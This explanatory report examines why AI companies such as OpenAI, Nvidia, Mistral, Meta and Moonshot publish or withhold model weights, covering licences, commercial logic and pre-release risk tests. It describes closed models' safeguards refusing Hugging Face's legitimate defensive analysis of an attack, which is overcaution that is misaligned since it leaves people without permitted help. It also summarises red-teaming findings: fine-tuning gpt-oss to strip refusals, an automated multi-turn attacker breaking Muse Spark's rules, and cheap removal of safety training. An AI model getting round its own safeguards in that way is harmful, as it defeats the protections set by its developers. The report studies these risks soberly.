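The extra training helped a lot in biology, mostly because the model stopped refusing and used the browser better, but the model still fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory procedures. The training barely helped with hacking. Every model scored zero in five simulated networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them, and that many attempts would tend to expose anyone attacking a live system.

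They concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either area. These findings contributed to the decision to publish.

The comparison with open models probably overstates the added risk, because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model and compared its worst case with the others' ordinary performance. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. OpenAI had already treated another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology that July, so current technology could reach the threshold, and the SecureBio tests put the altered gpt-oss about level with o3. Wallace and colleagues also list reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did, including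 more varied training data and more elaborate tools.

They acknowledge a further weakness in their method. If each developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already available, a series of small increases can take open models past any risk threshold without any single release looking decisive. They therefore want developers to judge absolute risk too, and they thought it possible that even small open models would reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

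Pre-release tests can also cover only a sample of what attackers will try. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger as saying that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang wants developers to specify the attacker's skills, money and time before they test. Wallace and colleagues did much of this, which makes their study easier to criticise and more useful to other developers than a refusal rate.

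In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models for sorting content by safety rules, and in July 2026 it signed a public letter on open weights. Its main products have stayed closed. All the releases it lists from late September to early November 2026, including several versions of GPT-6 and an image generator, are products it runs itself.

### What the change of owner explains

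OpenAI first withheld a model, GPT-2, while it was still purely a nonprofit, and it published GPT-2 in full after taking on investors. So the for-profit arm cannot have caused the initial caution, unless the founders were already planning for it. The 2025 restructuring doesn't mark a simple change from open to closed models either, because OpenAI had been closing its main models for five years by then, and it published gpt-oss twelve weeks before the foundation received its shares.

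Ownership explains more about GPT-3, because investors expect a return and publishing the weights would have undercut sales. But the cost of computing probably drove both the change in ownership and the move to closed weights. Training larger models took more money than donors had pledged, so OpenAI brought in investors and sold access. A nonprofit with the same ambitions and no investors would still have needed customers, and might have kept its weights closed for that reason.

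OpenAI's return to open weights in 2025 probably had little to do with its ownership. It had taken on new investors since 2020, but the nonprofit still controlled a for-profit arm with capped returns. The more important change was that a rival was giving away a model nearly as good as the ones OpenAI sold. Commercial ownership may still have influenced which model OpenAI released. The larger gpt-oss model was weaker than o3, which made it both safer to publish and less of a threat to sales. A clearer test of that influence would be whether OpenAI releases a model that passes the worst-case study and is also good enough to take customers from its best paid product.

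## Nvidia and Mistral: earning money from models anyone can download

OpenAI published a model weaker than the ones it sells. Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run many of the world's AI models, publishes even its largest language models, along with much of the data used to train them. Mistral, a French developer, also publishes most of its models, but it has no chip business to pay for them.

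### When giving a model away pays

Any business that opens a model risks losing sales to cheaper hosts, as Anthropic would if it published Claude's weights. But a free model can lead people to buy the company's other products, as a cheap printer leads people to buy ink. Opening the model raises total profit if the added profit on those products exceeds the profit lost on the model.

Opening a model raises a company's yearly profit if g × S × m is greater than L. Here, L is the yearly profit the company loses on the model by opening it, S is its yearly sales of other products, m is the share of those sales that is profit, and g is the proportion by which the free model raises them.

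Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chip maker sells $50 billion of chips a year at a 60% margin and gives up $300 million of profit by opening its model. If the free model raises chip sales by 2%, or $1 billion, the company makes an extra $600 million of profit on chips and comes out ahead. If sales rise by only 0.5%, it makes an extra $150 million and ends up worse off. It breaks even at 1%. A laboratory that sells only models has no other sales to make up for the lost profit, however popular its model becomes.

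The example assumes the model is already built, but a company that builds a model only to give it away must also earn back the cost of training. It also assumes that the extra sales go to the company that opened the model. If customers can run the model just as well on a rival's chips, the rival gets part of the gain. Opening a model therefore suits companies that already have a large share of the market for the other product.

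Opening a model may also help its developer build a better one later. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure this using 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team. They counted the Hugging Face developers who built on each model and scored its openness on six points, including weights, licence and training data. They estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its cost to the company. In their account, the rest comes from developers who adapt the model, because the owner can use their data, methods and bug reports in its next one. An extra 100 such developers was associated with a gain of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the average model scored about 0.2.

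The estimated split between early and late benefits is shaky. Jamison and Yu could not observe what openness costs a company, so they chose values that fit the decisions companies had actually made. Their method therefore assumes, rather than shows, that companies chose sensibly. The link to the next model's quality comes from 62 pairs of successive models and is statistically weak.

They also found that openness attracted fewer additional developers as models got stronger, and that above a quality score of about 0.43, more openness went with fewer developers. They suggest this is because strong models need so much hardware that few people can run them privately. A strong model also earns more when its owner sells access to it. Both effects discourage a laboratory from opening its best model, which fits OpenAI's choice of gpt-oss as a model to open. They should matter less to Nvidia, because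 it sells hardware.

### Nvidia's Nemotron models

Nvidia released the first of its Nemotron language models in November 2023. The largest so far, Nemotron 3 Ultra, came out in June 2026 with 550 billion weights, of which about 55 billion are active for each token. Nvidia published the weights, training data and training recipes, along with the practice environments where the model learned by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Nvidia disclosed far more than OpenAI did about gpt-oss, which lets other companies train their own versions of Nemotron.

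Nvidia used to write its own licences, but it released Ultra under OpenMDW, which the Linux Foundation wrote for open AI models. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads Nvidia's applied deep learning research, explained the change in an interview for ByteByteGo's *How NVIDIA Builds Open Models for the Age of AI*. He said that developers trust a shared licence more and that it makes clear they may use the models freely.

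When it came out, Ultra was the highest-scoring American open-weight model on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*. Chinese models were ahead on some tasks. In Nvidia's own comparison, Ultra scored 54% on a test of coding in a terminal, against 67% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and 64% for Z AI's GLM 5.1. Ultra came first at following instructions, with 82%.

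By 20 November 2026, Chinese developers held the first twelve places in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, which covers models with more than 150 billion weights. Nvidia did better in the next size down, where Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was in the top two of Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*. Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 on 1 December and plans to release the first model in that family in early 2027.

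Catanzaro gave a commercial reason for this. Every team that builds on an open model may later buy computing power, so Nvidia's business grows as AI does. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Makes Its Latest Show of Support for Open-Source AI* adds that businesses which pay nothing for a model have more left to spend on hardware. Free models also take revenue from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which could otherwise spend it on designing their own chips and buy fewer of Nvidia's.

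That argument explains why Nvidia wants open models to exist, but it doesn't fully explain why Nvidia trains its own. A customer who runs Kimi on Nvidia chips is worth as much to the company as one who runs Nemotron. Catanzaro's other reason is that Nvidia has to know where AI is going to design chips for it, and he thinks the best way to find out is to build models and put them in front of real users. Nvidia's *Open Secret* reports, for example, that researchers working on Nemotron developed a way to train models using only four bits for each number, which saves a lot of energy, and that the method is now influencing the design of future systems. Developing a model and a chip together also gives customers a reason to run that model on Nvidia hardware. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* describes this as a way to lock developers in and a response to the strength of Chinese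 open models.

Nvidia's real figures are much larger than the invented ones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. The company as a whole kept 74.8% of its revenue after direct production costs. At that margin, a 1% rise in data-centre sales would add about $800 million a quarter after those costs.

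Nvidia loses little by not selling its models, because selling models was never its main business. The cost that matters is building them. The Decoder reported in March that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion on open models over five years, or $1.3 billion a quarter. Nemotron would have to raise data-centre sales by about 1.6% to cover that. That spending could rise, because Nvidia has committed more than $100 billion over five years to computing capacity for its own use and expects a growing share of it to go to training open models, according to Mint's *Nvidia launches Nemotron 4 as Jensen Huang returns as CEO*. If all of it did, the required increase in sales would be around 6%.

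It is impossible to tell from Nvidia's accounts whether Nemotron achieves even 1.6%, because data-centre sales more than doubled in a year and an effect of that size would be too small to distinguish from the rest of the growth. Sales to the largest cloud companies rose 71% over the year, while sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses rose 195%. The second group includes many likely users of open models, so its faster growth may be a sign that Nemotron is helping. But this evidence is weak, because some of the smaller clouds may also rent their chips to developers of closed models. It would help to know how many new customers started with a Nemotron model and what they went on to buy.

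Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka rüzgarı sürüyor* (2026), a Turkish report on Nvidia's results. The purchase would make Nvidia the distributor of its rivals' open models. This makes sense because Nvidia profits when people run any open model on its chips, though rivals may worry that the site will favour Nemotron.

Some supporters of open models feared in November that Nvidia's enthusiasm for them depended on Jensen Huang, who left as chief executive and returned 11 days later. Huang co-founded Nvidia and backed the July 2026 letter against restricting open weights. His views surely matter, but a successor would still be selling chips and would have the same commercial reason to support open models.

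### Amazon's Ergo

The Next Platform's *The Open Agentic AI World According To Nvidia* called Nvidia perhaps the only company that can afford to give its models away. Amazon is now trying the same approach, with cloud computing as the product it sells. On 1 December 2026 it released Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion weights for coding and other long tasks. Its licence lets people run, change and redistribute the model, including in commercial products, if they follow Amazon's acceptable use policy.

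Customers can also pay Amazon to run Ergo, at $1 per million tokens sent and $3 per million received, according to *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (Shivam, 2026). On Amazon's own Trainium3 chips, the model produces more than 400 tokens a second, and a faster mode, still in limited preview, reaches 2,200. Amazon unveiled new ways to rent those chips at the same event, according to *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model* (Moore, 2026). So Amazon can let others offer the model and still hope to win customers by running it faster.

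Amazon probably gives up little in return. It had released no new models for a while, so it had few sales of its own models to lose. It also sells access to Claude, and Ergo could take some of that business. But in Amazon's internal software engineering test, Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro and scored below Anthropic's Opus 5.5, so customers with the hardest work still have a reason to pay for Claude.

### Mistral's mixed licences

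Mistral doesn't sell chips or run a giant cloud business. Three French researchers, two from Meta and one from Google DeepMind, founded it in April 2023, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*. It has always released some models for free, but the terms vary by model.

| Model | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Large 2 | July 2024 | Weights free for research and non-commercial use; businesses pay |
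| Medium 3 | May 2025 | No public weights |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | Weights under Apache 2.0, free for any use |
| Small 4 | March 2026 | Weights under Apache 2.0 |
| Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Weights under a modified version of MIT, a permissive software licence |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | Free to run and fine-tune, including commercially; anyone offering it as a service needs a separate licence |

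Mistral AI explained its first restrictions in 2024, when it introduced a non-commercial licence for Codestral, a model for writing code. The company said it was happy to see partners build profitable products on its models, but that this did not always contribute to its own success, research and independence.

Mistral compromised with Large 4 by offering it through its API before releasing the weights. It launched a preview on 6 October 2026, promised the weights by the end of the month, and published them on 29 October, so it controlled all access to the model for about three weeks. It also used that time to improve the model. The Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026) says that the final version had three more weeks of reinforcement learning than the preview.

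The licence affects revenue for much longer than the delay did. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has about a trillion weights, and all of Mistral's examples run it on eight graphics chips. Most small businesses will therefore need another company to host it, and the licence requires that company to get Mistral's permission.

Suppose, for example, that Mistral could make €100 million a year by keeping a model closed. Under Apache 2.0, cheaper hosts might take €80 million of that. If hosts have to pay for a licence, Mistral might lose only the €20 million from customers who run the model themselves, and a modest gain in its other business would make up for it. Nvidia can accept a large loss on its models because its gains elsewhere may be larger, but Mistral has to keep the loss small.

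This only works if customers want Large 4 enough to accept the restriction. Mistral says the model has the highest score of any Western open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' main index, but concedes that Chinese models score higher. Mistral also has to compete with Nvidia's free models. Several hosts sell access to Nemotron 3 Ultra, at a median price of $0.60 per million tokens sent and $2.60 per million received. Mistral charges $1.50 and $7.50 for the smaller Medium 3.5, according to heise online's *Mistral AI*. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* reports that Mistral is also one of the partners helping Nvidia to build Nemotron 4.

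Mistral offers a specialised version of Large 4 for defending against cyberattacks only to chosen partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense. It also keeps its training data private. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* found no information on that model's training data, even though the model's Apache licence puts almost no limits on use. Publishing the data would mostly help Mistral's competitors, whereas Nvidia benefits from publishing its data because customers who train their own models need more chips.

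The licence terms of one Mistral model may not apply to the next. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) recommends checking each model separately, because several developers mix free and restricted licences within one model family.

### What Mistral sells

Mistral earns money by selling API access to its models and by selling software and services to businesses. One product, Le Chat Enterprise, connects a chatbot to a company's internal documents. When it launched, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *7th May 2025* that customers can install it on their own servers. That suits banks, hospitals and ministries that don't want to send confidential files to someone else's computers.

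Mistral can give a paying customer a model to install privately, under contract, without publishing the weights. It launched Le Chat Enterprise on the same day as Medium 3, whose weights it did not publish. Publishing the weights also helps Mistral because engineers can try a model before their employer buys anything, and customers know they could keep running it if Mistral raised its prices or went out of business.

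That assurance became more valuable after the US order against Anthropic in June 2026. The Russian-language report on Large 4 says such restrictions increased demand for European AI that doesn't depend on American export rules. Heise online describes Medium 3.5 as a model for buyers who care more about low prices, running the model themselves and keeping their data under European control than about the highest test scores. Mistral is borrowing $830 million for a data centre near Paris to also serve customers who want a European supplier but don't want to run the machines.

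Investors seem to believe in this demand. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round, which Mistral called the largest equity round ever for a European technology company. Nvidia's profit in a single quarter was about twenty times the amount Mistral raised. The funding is weak evidence of whether giving models away makes money for Mistral, because investors may be betting on its services or on European governments' wish for a local supplier, and either could support a company that published no models. Figures on how many paying customers first came to Mistral through a free model would help to settle this.

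Downloading a Chinese model or one of Nvidia's gives a European government the same protection against being cut off. Mistral adds a European company that can install the model, maintain it and answer for it under European law. The independence it offers does not extend to hardware. Mistral trained Large 3 on 3,000 Nvidia chips, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*, and prepared a compressed version of Large 4 for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A ministry that installs Large 4 on its own servers is safe from an order like the one in June, but it will probably run the model on American chips.

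## Meta: open, then closed, then both

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns nearly all its money from advertising, so, like Nvidia, it can give models away without losing its main income. From 2023 to 2025 it published the weights of its Llama models. In April 2026 it released a stronger model, Muse Spark, but did not publish the weights. In October it published the weights of a later version, three days after launching an even stronger closed model.

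### Llama and its licences

Meta gave the first Llama, in February 2023, only to researchers who applied for it and agreed not to use it commercially. Someone leaked the weights within about a week. Llama 2 followed in July 2023, and almost anyone could download it and use it commercially. According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), the Llama models gave Meta influence over how others built AI, even as rivals earned more by selling access.

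Llama 2's licence required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, which Meta could refuse. This affected a few very large companies and left hosting providers free to sell access. The licence also prohibited using Llama's outputs to improve other language models, a restriction Meta dropped in July 2024. From Llama 3 onwards, developers had to state that their products were built on Llama. A separate policy banned some uses, including military ones.

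Meta had no practical way to enforce those bans. In November 2024 Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama to develop AI tools, and Meta replied that its policy prohibited this. Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* called the reply meaningless, because Meta could not take the model back. It also cited a study that removed Llama 2's safety training for $200.

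Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, gave his reasons for publishing the models in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Meta did not sell access to its models, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue. He also argued that outside developers would make Llama better and cheaper to run, and that Meta would not have to depend on a rival's closed system, as it did on Apple's rules for phone apps. Since Meta's loss from releasing Llama was close to zero, even a small benefit would justify it.

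The letter also made the safety argument that if AI is widespread, large institutions can use it to keep smaller bad actors in check. Zuckerberg later expanded on this argument. A year after the letter, he was more guarded, writing that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open.

### Muse Spark and its safety report

Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to get better benchmark scores. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a data company, and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Muse Spark, launched on 8 April 2026, was the first model from his new unit.

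It was also Meta's first major model without open weights. People could use it through the Meta AI assistant, and a few selected partners could try an API. Kahn points out that this made it harder to access than the paid models of Meta's rivals.

Meta published its safety findings on 28 April in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*. The company had tested the model's scientific knowledge, its ability to fix failing laboratory work, and its skill at the difficult steps in making chemical or biological weapons. Meta rated the model's chemical and biological risk without safeguards as "high", meaning it could not rule out that a public release would materially help someone carry out the attacks its risk framework describes. With safeguards, it rated the risk "moderate or lower", the level the framework requires for release. It rated hacking and loss of human control as moderate or lower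 too.

The safeguards included refusals, systems to detect and deter people who kept trying to misuse the model, and monitoring of users' behaviour over long periods. On one test of dangerous biology requests, Muse Spark refused 98%, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But an automated attacker that could adapt over several turns got Muse Spark to produce content that broke Meta's rules in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 31.7% for Opus and 37.6% for GPT-5.4.

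Wang said that the chemical and biological finding ruled out releasing the weights. Some of the safeguards depend on Meta running the model. Meta gave the lower rating to Muse Spark as deployed in Meta AI, on its own computers, and the refusal scores also came from that system. Anyone who downloaded the weights would escape Meta's monitoring and could train away the refusals. Meta had also filtered the training data, which is harder to undo because the user would have to teach the model what it never learned. A downloaded Muse Spark would still probably be closer to the "high" rating than to the lower one.

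Meta also had a strong commercial reason to keep the weights private. The Decoder noted at the time that Meta's huge spending on computing and staff had to start paying for itself. *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes how Meta first sold access to its models in July, with an updated Muse Spark 1.1. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument had rested on Meta not selling access, so it no longer fully applied. The closed release worried developers who had built on Llama, according to *Life After Llama*, although Wang said from the start that Meta planned to open future versions.

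### Muse Glimmer and the August essay

The first of these, Muse Glimmer, came on 10 August 2026. It has 30 billion weights, and Meta distilled it from Muse Spark. It can run on a home computer with a single graphics chip, according to *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (Sunnetci, 2026). Meta released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model at the time, "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

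On the same day, Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that the greatest danger from AI far more capable than people is that a few companies or governments will control it. He proposed giving it to everyone, and called open models an important way to prevent centralisation. However, he said only that Meta would release "some" open models.

Zuckerberg also asked the US government not to restrict open models, to ease limits on the data American developers can train on, and to protect distillation. These requests would help Meta. Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) observes that light rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic. Nolan suggests that openness might set Meta apart from those companies after its recent models fell short of theirs. A company in third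 or fourth place loses less by sharing a model than the leader does, and gains more when the leaders' products get cheaper.

### Whether wide distribution works as a safeguard

Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superhuman hacking system, that person could break into almost anything. If everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair flaws, making all systems more secure. He expects people, companies and governments to check one another in the same way. He also expects police and armies to get more out of the same models than criminals, because they would have more computing power.

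The example compares a single owner with everybody, but several rival companies already sell closed models to hundreds of millions of people, and Zuckerberg plans to offer free versions to billions. Most of his argument therefore supports cheap access, which a company can provide through an app. Publishing the weights also gives people access that the developer cannot refuse or withdraw.

Defenders sometimes need that. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, including Claude Opus, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own machines, according to The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres*.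 The example supports Zuckerberg's argument, and he uses it in his essay, but it is only one case. A programme that vetted security teams in advance might have solved the same problem with a closed model.

In hacking, attackers and defenders both want to find the flaw first, so spreading the tool can help defenders who patch quickly, but many organisations are slow to patch. Zuckerberg seems to accept this for the near term, because he wants developers to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that engineers can repair critical systems early. That gives chosen defenders a head start, much as Anthropic's Project Glasswing does, but Zuckerberg does not want it to delay public release significantly.

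Wide distribution helps much less against biological weapons. If one person uses a model to help make a pathogen, giving the model to everyone else does not protect them from infection. They need vaccines, treatments and controls on dangerous materials, and these take time. Zuckerberg mostly proposes measures like these for biology. He also points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, and says Meta should adjust its approach if harmful cases appear. With an open model, Meta could adjust only its later releases.

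RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) supports part of his case. In this interview, Steph Guerra, who leads the American research institute's work on AI and biotechnology, says that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, then build, test and release the agent. Her team therefore recommends defences throughout that process, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. But its first line of defence is to control access to information through stronger safeguards and restricted access to models, and an open release gives up most of that control.

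Zuckerberg applies the same reasoning to AI systems that might escape human control, arguing that many agents with different owners would keep each other in check. His argument depends on the agents having different faults. If people built most of them on a few popular open models, many would share the same faults.

Wide distribution could plausibly make computer systems safer in the long run, but it does little to protect against biological attack, one of the risks Meta had rated "high" in April.

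### Muse Spark Open

Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, more than nine weeks after promising it. The model has 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active for each token. Meta says it is the first model of its class to run on desktop computers, using two linked Apple machines with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) calls it the most capable American open-weight model to date. The word "American" matters because Chinese models held the top twelve places in Artificial Analysis' November ranking, so Muse Spark Open was thirteenth at best.

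Muse Spark Open comes under a new Muse Model License. According to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, the main restriction is that large companies must notify Meta and sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model through an API or similar service. This applies to any company that, together with its affiliates, has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over the past twelve months. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi has a similar clause. Products built on Muse Spark Open must carry its name. The licence also bans some uses, but Meta can enforce these bans no better than it could Llama's. Developers may use the model to distil smaller ones, in keeping with Zuckerberg's essay.

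The new threshold differs from Llama's because Meta's business has changed. Llama's limit of 700 million users excluded a few companies about as large as Meta. The new limit applies to any hosting provider of moderate size, because these providers now compete with Meta's own API. Anyone who runs the model for their own work pays nothing, and Meta loses little as a result, since few people will buy two expensive computers to avoid an API bill.

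Muse Wonder, the stronger model Meta had launched three days earlier, stayed closed. Wang said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. In his essay, Zuckerberg had written that the most dangerous scenario was leading developers training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. Meta lets people use Muse Wonder, so it isn't keeping the model entirely to itself, but it applies the argument for giving everyone the weights only to its second-best model.

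### What changed between April and October

The two models are different versions, and Muse Spark Open had extra safety training. According to Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*, this was meant to make it harder to misuse when someone runs it without outside guardrails. Meta reports "strong safeguards" across the risks it measured, but we can't tell from the released version's refusals how it will behave after someone tampers with it. RAND tested several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Guerra doubts whether anyone will manage to build safeguards that resist tampering. To replace the monitoring that Meta relied on in April, the usual extra training would therefore have to work much better than it has in other models.

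The underlying capability is unlikely to have gone away. In June, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covered a version that uses several AI agents on one problem, and Meta still could not rule out that, without safeguards, it posed "high" chemical and biological risk. Making a later version less capable in those subjects would take deliberate work, such as removing more of the relevant training data.

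Meta may also have changed its standard. It assessed Muse Spark under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and Muse Spark Open under a Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, though the new name does not prove that the threshold moved. In August Zuckerberg also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model meets them. This adds oversight, but he controls 61% of the company's votes, according to Fortune, and so has the decisive say in who the directors are.

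The models already available to everyone had improved too. OpenAI had justified publishing gpt-oss partly by arguing that existing open models were nearly as useful to an attacker. In its April report, Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on steps that are hard for would-be attackers. The table shows the scores.

| Hard steps tested | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
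|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out the operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

One open model already matched or beat Muse Spark on two of the three tests. This makes the October release easier to defend, since an attacker could have downloaded something similar months earlier. It also weakens the April explanation, because the same comparison would have supported publishing Muse Spark then, at least for biology. This kind of comparison has a weakness, though, because small increases in risk can add up, as OpenAI's staff acknowledged in their gpt-oss study.

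Commercial timing is a simpler explanation for the sequence. In April, Muse Spark was Meta's best model and its proof that it had recovered from Llama 4. By mid-October, Meta had a better model to sell, and the new licence protected the company from the larger hosting providers. If Meta publishes Muse Wonder's weights soon after releasing its successor, that will be evidence that the delay depends more on the product cycle than on the risk.

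Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open does not settle the question. It says the model met the thresholds for release, refers readers to a model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon". To explain the change, that report would need to show how the model scores on April's chemical and biological tests after a skilled team tried to remove its safeguards, as OpenAI's staff did with gpt-oss. It would also need to state whether the threshold has changed since April, and whether Meta judged the risk in absolute terms or against other open models. If the report gives only refusal rates, April's "high" rating will remain the better guide to what a determined user could get from the weights.

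## Moonshot AI: open weights with a charge for large resellers

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company with about 300 staff. Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had also worked at Meta and Google, founded it in early 2023. Unlike Meta, which can earn its money from advertising while it gives models away, Moonshot has only its Kimi models to sell. It still publishes the weights of its best models, but since July 2026 it has required the larger companies that resell access to them to make a deal with it first.

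### Why a company with one product opens it

Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and it attracted so few users that the company decided to open later generations, according to Graham Webster and Kevin Xu in *Kimi's Tightrope*. Moonshot has less to gain from open models than Nvidia does, because it has no chips or cloud service for a free model to promote. But it also had few sales to lose, because hardly anyone was buying Kimi.

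Moonshot's open weights brought it attention first and then customers. Webster and Xu say that practically nobody in the United States had heard of the company until programmers found its open models good and cheap for coding. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and the delivery company DoorDash gives lower-level work to Kimi K2.6, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Investors valued Moonshot at more than $20 billion in May 2026 and about $50 billion by October.

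Moonshot also lacks the chips to serve everyone who wants Kimi. After it released K2.5 in January, some businesses offered tens of millions of dollars in spending commitments and prepayments to get priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026). In July, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers two days after launching K3. Companies that run Kimi on their own chips often serve customers Moonshot would have had to turn away. Some of those customers would never have sent confidential data to a Chinese company anyway.

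This strategy's weakness is that the hosts keep the money. In a Herald Business article that draws on New York Times reporting, the analyst Wei Shen calls an open model "a powerful distribution strategy" but not a complete business model. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes openness in the same article as a challenger's tactic. If he is right, openness should become less attractive as the challenger catches up, since the developer of a famous model has sales to lose.

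### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). About 104 billion of them are active for each token. The file takes up 1.56 terabytes. Few people own a machine that can run K3, so most will use it through Moonshot or a hosting provider.

For eleven days, K3 was available only through Moonshot's own apps and API. Moonshot then published the weights on 27 July, the date it had promised, with a 47-page technical report. It said it was using the interval to help hosts and open-source maintainers prepare. The delay also gave British and American government evaluators time to test the model's hacking ability before anyone could download it, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

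Mistral also later kept Large 4 to itself for about three weeks. A head start lets the developer make every sale while interest is highest. But Moonshot had to turn new subscribers away for much of its head start, so it probably earned less than it could have.

### The licence

Moonshot AI's licence for K3 gives anyone free permission to use, change, fine-tune, share and sell the model, subject to five clauses. The first only requires people to keep the copyright notice and obey the law.

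The second clause, which contains the charge, applies to any company that runs a "model as a service" business, meaning it gives outsiders access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. Selling an API normally counts, but selling a finished product that uses the model only inside particular features does not, nor does passing requests on to a model that someone else hosts.

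A company in that business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together have had more than $20 million in revenue, from any source, over any twelve consecutive months. It needs the agreement before using K3, or any model derived from it, for any commercial purpose. A large cloud provider that resells models therefore needs the agreement even to build K3 into its email software. Webster and Xu call the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

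The third clause requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot has had a similar rule since K2 in July 2025. The fourth clause lifts both requirements for internal use, where outsiders get neither the model nor its outputs, and for anyone who uses K3 through Moonshot or a host it has certified. The fifth disclaims any warranty.

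The licence doesn't name a price. TMTPost's *免费的代价*, a Chinese-language article, explains that passing $20 million starts a negotiation, and that the idea of an automatic fee is a common misreading. In late August, anonymous sources said Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of K3 revenue in early talks. One obstacle was measuring that revenue. Large cloud companies sell bundles of services under discounted annual contracts, so K3 may be one item in a bill for tens of millions of dollars. Moonshot can't check the amount without usage records, but the cloud company has to protect its customers' data.

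A hypothetical hosting provider with $60 million in revenue over the past year would need an agreement with Moonshot to sell K3 through its API, because it runs a model-as-a-service business and its revenue is above the $20 million threshold. If it agreed to a 30% share and sold $5 million of K3 access, it would owe Moonshot $1.5 million. It would need the agreement even if it expected to sell only $50,000. An independent host with $5 million in total revenue could sell K3 without paying Moonshot until its revenue passed that threshold.

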